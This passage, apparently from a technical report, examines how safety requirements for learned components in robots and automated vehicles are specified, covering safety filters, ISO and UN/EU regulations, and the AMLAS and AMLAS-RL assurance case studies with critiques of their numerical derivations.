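Zheng and colleagues would also change the product's design so that "foundation models", by which they mean large general models, including VLAs, assist a system without directly controlling it. A vision-language model would turn camera images into a symbolic world model, an explicit list of objects, their properties and their relations. Conventional software could then apply rules to that list, such as "no hot object within 1 metre of a child".

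Along with a label such as "pedestrian", the interface would have to carry the evidence for it, the time and place for which it is valid, its uncertainty, and the conditions in which the model is reliable. The model must also be able to report "unknown". If a school bus's lamps are hidden, for example, the model could report their state as unknown, but someone would still have to decide what the car does in that case.

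The agenda concentrates proofs on the parts with exact definitions, which are the rules, the interfaces and the fallback controller. It does not try to prove that the foundation model is correct. The product runs in a simplex architecture, which switches to the fallback controller when a threshold is crossed, such as a limit on uncertainty. These thresholds are set by testing, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they are not formal guarantees.

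This proposal is demanding because robot makers are moving in the opposite direction. A VLA is attractive because nobody has to build a list of objects, and such a list may omit something important, such as steam rising from the pan. One compromise is to keep the VLA and add a filter. *VLSA* proposes a layer that enforces explicit constraints on a VLA's actions while it operates, without retraining the model.

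A simple filter of this kind shows what a manufacturer would have to add. Suppose a depth camera measures the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest stationary obstacle, and the hand must stay at least 10 centimetres away. With a control barrier function, the filter can limit the speed at which the hand approaches:

approach speed ≤ α (distance − 0.1 m)

If α is 1 per second, the hand may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second from 0.5 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second from 0.2 metres away.

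The filter enforces a hard constraint, provided that the measured distance is correct and the motors carry out their commands. Its failure rate therefore depends mainly on the depth camera, which may not detect a glass door. The filter also doesn't account for heat, so it would keep the robot's hand away from the child but still let the robot set the hot pan down within the child's reach.

Combining the filter with a model that assesses the scene would cover more hazards. If the model detects a hot pan and a child, the filter keeps the pan at least a metre from the child. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a related arrangement, in which high-level reasoning about safety can trigger low-level systems such as collision avoidance. The filter enforces the distance as a hard constraint, but only after the model detects the hazard. If the model fails to detect the child in one kitchen in a hundred,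 the filter has no rule to enforce there.

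## What safety standards and regulators accept as a specification

None of these methods removes every error, so regulators and auditors have to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. They base that decision largely on documents the manufacturer writes. The main standards and laws for cars, aircraft and machinery call for written requirements, stated operating conditions, and evidence that the product is acceptably safe. They do not require a specification in temporal logic or any other formal language.

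### What car makers must write down

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera network misses a pedestrian in the rain. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes both as insufficient for highly automated cars. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on safety requirements for learned components and their data. UL 4600 requires a safety case that covers the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes.

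ISO 26262 also grades the notations engineers may use to write safety requirements. For the two highest integrity levels, it "highly recommends" semi-formal notation, such as diagrams with defined symbols. At every level, it only "recommends" formal notation, so a company can comply without it.

The newest rules also rely on safety cases. In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A parallel technical regulation also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No. 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them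 do (United Nations notice, 2026).

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the technical regulation sets no single performance threshold.

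Cars must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A proposal in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they determine that level and does not favor any approach. For example, a company could use statistics on human drivers or model how a careful driver would behave.

### Exact rules in a European law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs the approval of driverless vehicles that operate in set areas or on set routes, and of automated parking. Some of its requirements are vague, such as keeping "appropriate distances". It also requires vehicles to obey local traffic rules, which adds laws written in ordinary language to the specification without translating them into formal constraints.

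Other duties are exact. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed, β the vehicle's maximum deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ the delay before it brakes (0.1 seconds) and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. The formula uses the same physics as the safe following distance but gives a time. A program could check a recorded drive against it.

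The rule assumes that the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Vehicles must meet the rule "independently of environmental conditions", but no ordinary car can brake at 6 m/s² on ice. Manufacturers define the operational design domain themselves, so they can resolve this by excluding ice from it.

The regulation requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle need only reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

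Taken literally, the rule for visible pedestrians would require a vehicle at 60 km/h to slow down for anyone standing within 2.3 metres of its path who might step out. By the law's braking figures, the vehicle needs 1.64 seconds of warning at that speed, and a person walking at 5 km/h covers 2.3 metres in that time. The law's suggested guidance for demonstrating compliance is a set of scenarios from Euro NCAP, a car-safety testing programme. Testing with these scenarios can show that the vehicle stops in them, but not that it stops for every pedestrian.

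The regulation sets exact rules, but manufacturers may use different parameters for some of them if they document those parameters and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

### A target rate and a hard constraint in one safety case

A footnote in the same regulation suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

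A target rate permits some failures, whereas a hard constraint permits none. Only a large amount of driving can show whether a fleet meets a target rate. One collision with a visible pedestrian breaks the pedestrian rule, but it does not prove that the fleet misses its target. A fleet could also meet its target despite repeated violations of one rule, like those that led to Waymo's school-bus recall.

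A safety case can include both a hard constraint and a target rate. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. Suppose the main claim is that a car causes fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Engineers prove the hard constraint that the car's safety filter never lets it hit a pedestrian whom it has detected in time. Because this proof assumes timely detection, they must also show how rarely detection comes too late. If the car meets ten crossing pedestrians an hour and every late detection is fatal, detection must be late in fewer than one encounter in 100 million to meet the target rate.

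### Aircraft, machinery and the AI Act

The European aviation regulator, EASA, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. Applicants must define the conditions in which a learned component will work, set requirements for its data and justify its expected performance on new data. They may use formal methods as evidence but don't have to. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are working together on ARP6983/ED-324, which covers the development process for products with learned components.

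The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires that a control system with "self-evolving" behaviour not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. For a robot arm, the movement limit is close to a hard constraint and is easier to check than the task limit, because a program can check whether the arm has left a defined space.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have representative data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare. Most of these rules do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws. The original start dates were August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on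 AI, has since entered into force. The Commission had proposed this law to postpone the start dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### One pedestrian requirement, from the road to the data

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build a safety case for a learned component. SMIRK's developers used this method. It has six stages, and developers write part of the argument at each one. The guidance illustrates the early stages with a pedestrian detector:

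1. **Scope.** The system's safety analysis gives the component a requirement in ordinary language. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position.
2. **Requirements on the learned component.** Boxes around pedestrians may be at most 10% larger than necessary. The network must locate them to within 5 pixels and identify anyone present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in the expected lighting and whatever their pose.
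3. **Data requirements.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For example, the camera position must match the car's, the images must cover every time of day, and labellers must mark the part of each pedestrian nearest the road.
4. **Learning.** Developers train the network and test it internally.
5. **Verification.** They check the network against its requirements using separate data.
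6. **Deployment.** They install the network and test it as part of the whole system.

The numbers in the second stage are only illustrations, but such figures are hard to justify. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, a sideways error of 5 pixels shifts the estimated position by only 25 centimetres. But if the software calculates distance from where the pedestrian's feet touch the road, an error of 5 pixels up or down gives a distance of 60 or 43 metres. Whether either estimate still counts as the "correct position" depends on how the car brakes.

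The accuracy figure of 0.93 is even harder to connect to safety. Accuracy normally means the share of all answers that are correct, so if 93% of the test images contain no pedestrian, a detector that never reports anyone scores 0.93. It also meets the requirement on box size, because it produces no boxes. Hawkins and colleagues warn developers not to rely on a single measure.

Even if 0.93 means that the network finds 93% of pedestrians, that figure is per image, while the target in the earlier example allows one failure in 100 million encounters. Misses in seven consecutive images would be rare enough to meet that target if they were independent, but SMIRK's developers recognised that they are not.

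The labels add further uncertainty. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a medical neural network that made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins acknowledge that AMLAS offers no detailed guidance on how to write requirements for learned components, how to judge them or how to show where they came from.

### Where the justification is weakest

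Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to provide those missing links in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. Their example is a network that finds lane markings for a car on an American highway. A pedestrian detector would need the same kind of reasoning.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Fails to stay in its safe driving area less than once in 100 million hours |
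| Perception | Sideways position is not wrong by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 images in a row |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, with further limits on missed and false markings |
| Data | Left to future work |

The largest gap is between perception and the network. Shahbeigi and colleagues allow a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ that errors persist for 143 images. They assume that errors cluster, using a growth factor of 1.05 per image, and conclude that the network may be wrong in at most 2.7% of images. This figure follows if P is the chance of an error in the first image and each later image has a 5% higher chance than the one before:

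P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … (143 terms) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

But with P at 2.7%, the terms exceed 1 from the 76th image onwards, and no probability can be greater than 1. Capping them at 1 would raise the permitted error rate to about 24%. If one error instead guaranteed errors in all the following images, the permitted rate would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The requirement therefore depends almost entirely on the case study's assumption about how errors cluster.

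An error rate of 2.7% corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the final requirement is only 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the stricter figure against safeguards elsewhere in the car and the results of offline validation, but they don't show the calculation. This is the weakest step in the derivation. Other safeguards can justify a looser requirement, but only if someone calculates how much they help. Validation results are a worse reason, because a requirement adjusted to fit a network's results is no longer an independent test of that network.

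The case study still makes the problem easier to find because it records the reason for each step. It also does not rely on probabilities for systematic failures, which can recur whenever the same conditions arise. Developers must eliminate these failures, and they must repeat the safety process after any reproducible failure found in validation.

### Components trained by reinforcement

A reinforcement-learning component learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, so it has no fixed set of labelled images. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. At the data stage, developers write plans for training, testing and verification instead of collecting datasets. The requirements for relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data apply to the simulator and the situations it generates.

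Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must avoid an obstacle and limit its time in zones that could damage its cargo.

| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification tests | Tests starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Spend at most 20 time steps in the zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |

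The vehicle met its requirements in the developers' tests, but a separate verification team found that it failed when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the data stage.

Both teams compared the average time spent in the zones with the time limit, although the limit reads like a hard constraint on each mission. If a quarter of missions spent 50 steps in the zones and the rest spent 4, the average would be 15.5, but a quarter of missions would break the limit. The result for reaching the goal is also uncertain, because a score of 60.2% over 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 57%.

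The verification team also wrote formal properties for a model checker. The printed formula swaps the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so it requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results match the intended meaning, so this may be only a printing error. A model checker would have accepted either version because both are well formed.

### Flexible evidence or loose requirements

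Supporters of the present arrangement argue that regulators should accept different kinds of evidence. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), part of a project for the British transport ministry, advised against prescriptive approval of low-speed automated vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standard way to demonstrate its safety. Safety cases would let manufacturers try different methods while giving regulators a full record to examine.

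Safety cases can combine a proof about the filter with tests of the cameras and reports from the road. Nobody can yet provide a formal proof for a camera network, so a law requiring one could not be met. But accepting only test mileage would exclude useful proofs about controllers.

Under the European regulation, manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria and operational design domain, so they may choose requirements that are easy to meet. If a company requires an accuracy of 0.889, a test can confirm that the network reaches it without showing that 0.889 is enough. A requirement can also be too vague to test, such as one that the system work in "the defined range of lighting conditions" when nobody has defined the range.

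Regulators have some protection against weak numbers in a manufacturer's safety argument. The European regulation requires authorities to check the argument through targeted tests and to verify that the manufacturer follows its documented processes. An amendment by the European Commission (2026) requires manufacturers to extend their safety management to suppliers, which matters when they buy a learned component. But an authority can spot a weak number only if it asks how the manufacturer derived it and has the expertise to judge the answer.

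The National Academies support using mixed evidence. However, they conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they do not account for rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. They want the components redesigned to maintain verified accuracy throughout those conditions.

Their findings would make specifications more demanding. Developers should state how much training data a component needs and what kinds of variation the data must contain. Components should report how uncertain they are, and those reports should be reliable. When a component is 99% sure that a pedestrian will go to one of several places, the pedestrian should do so 99% of the time. Testers should check that a network has not learned a misleading shortcut like the bear classifier's.

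The National Academies propose different accuracy targets for different scenarios, because errors do more harm in some than in others. This would stop good results on empty roads from hiding poor results at crossings. One team should write the verification requirements and another should collect the data for them.

Some assumptions would remain untested when a product goes on sale. The National Academies find that developers cannot check beforehand whether their data cover every important way in which new objects or conditions will differ from familiar ones. They therefore call for companies to keep detecting such cases on the road, collecting data on them and retraining the component. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, similarly describes the UN rules as a beginning rather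 than "the definitive validation of this technology".
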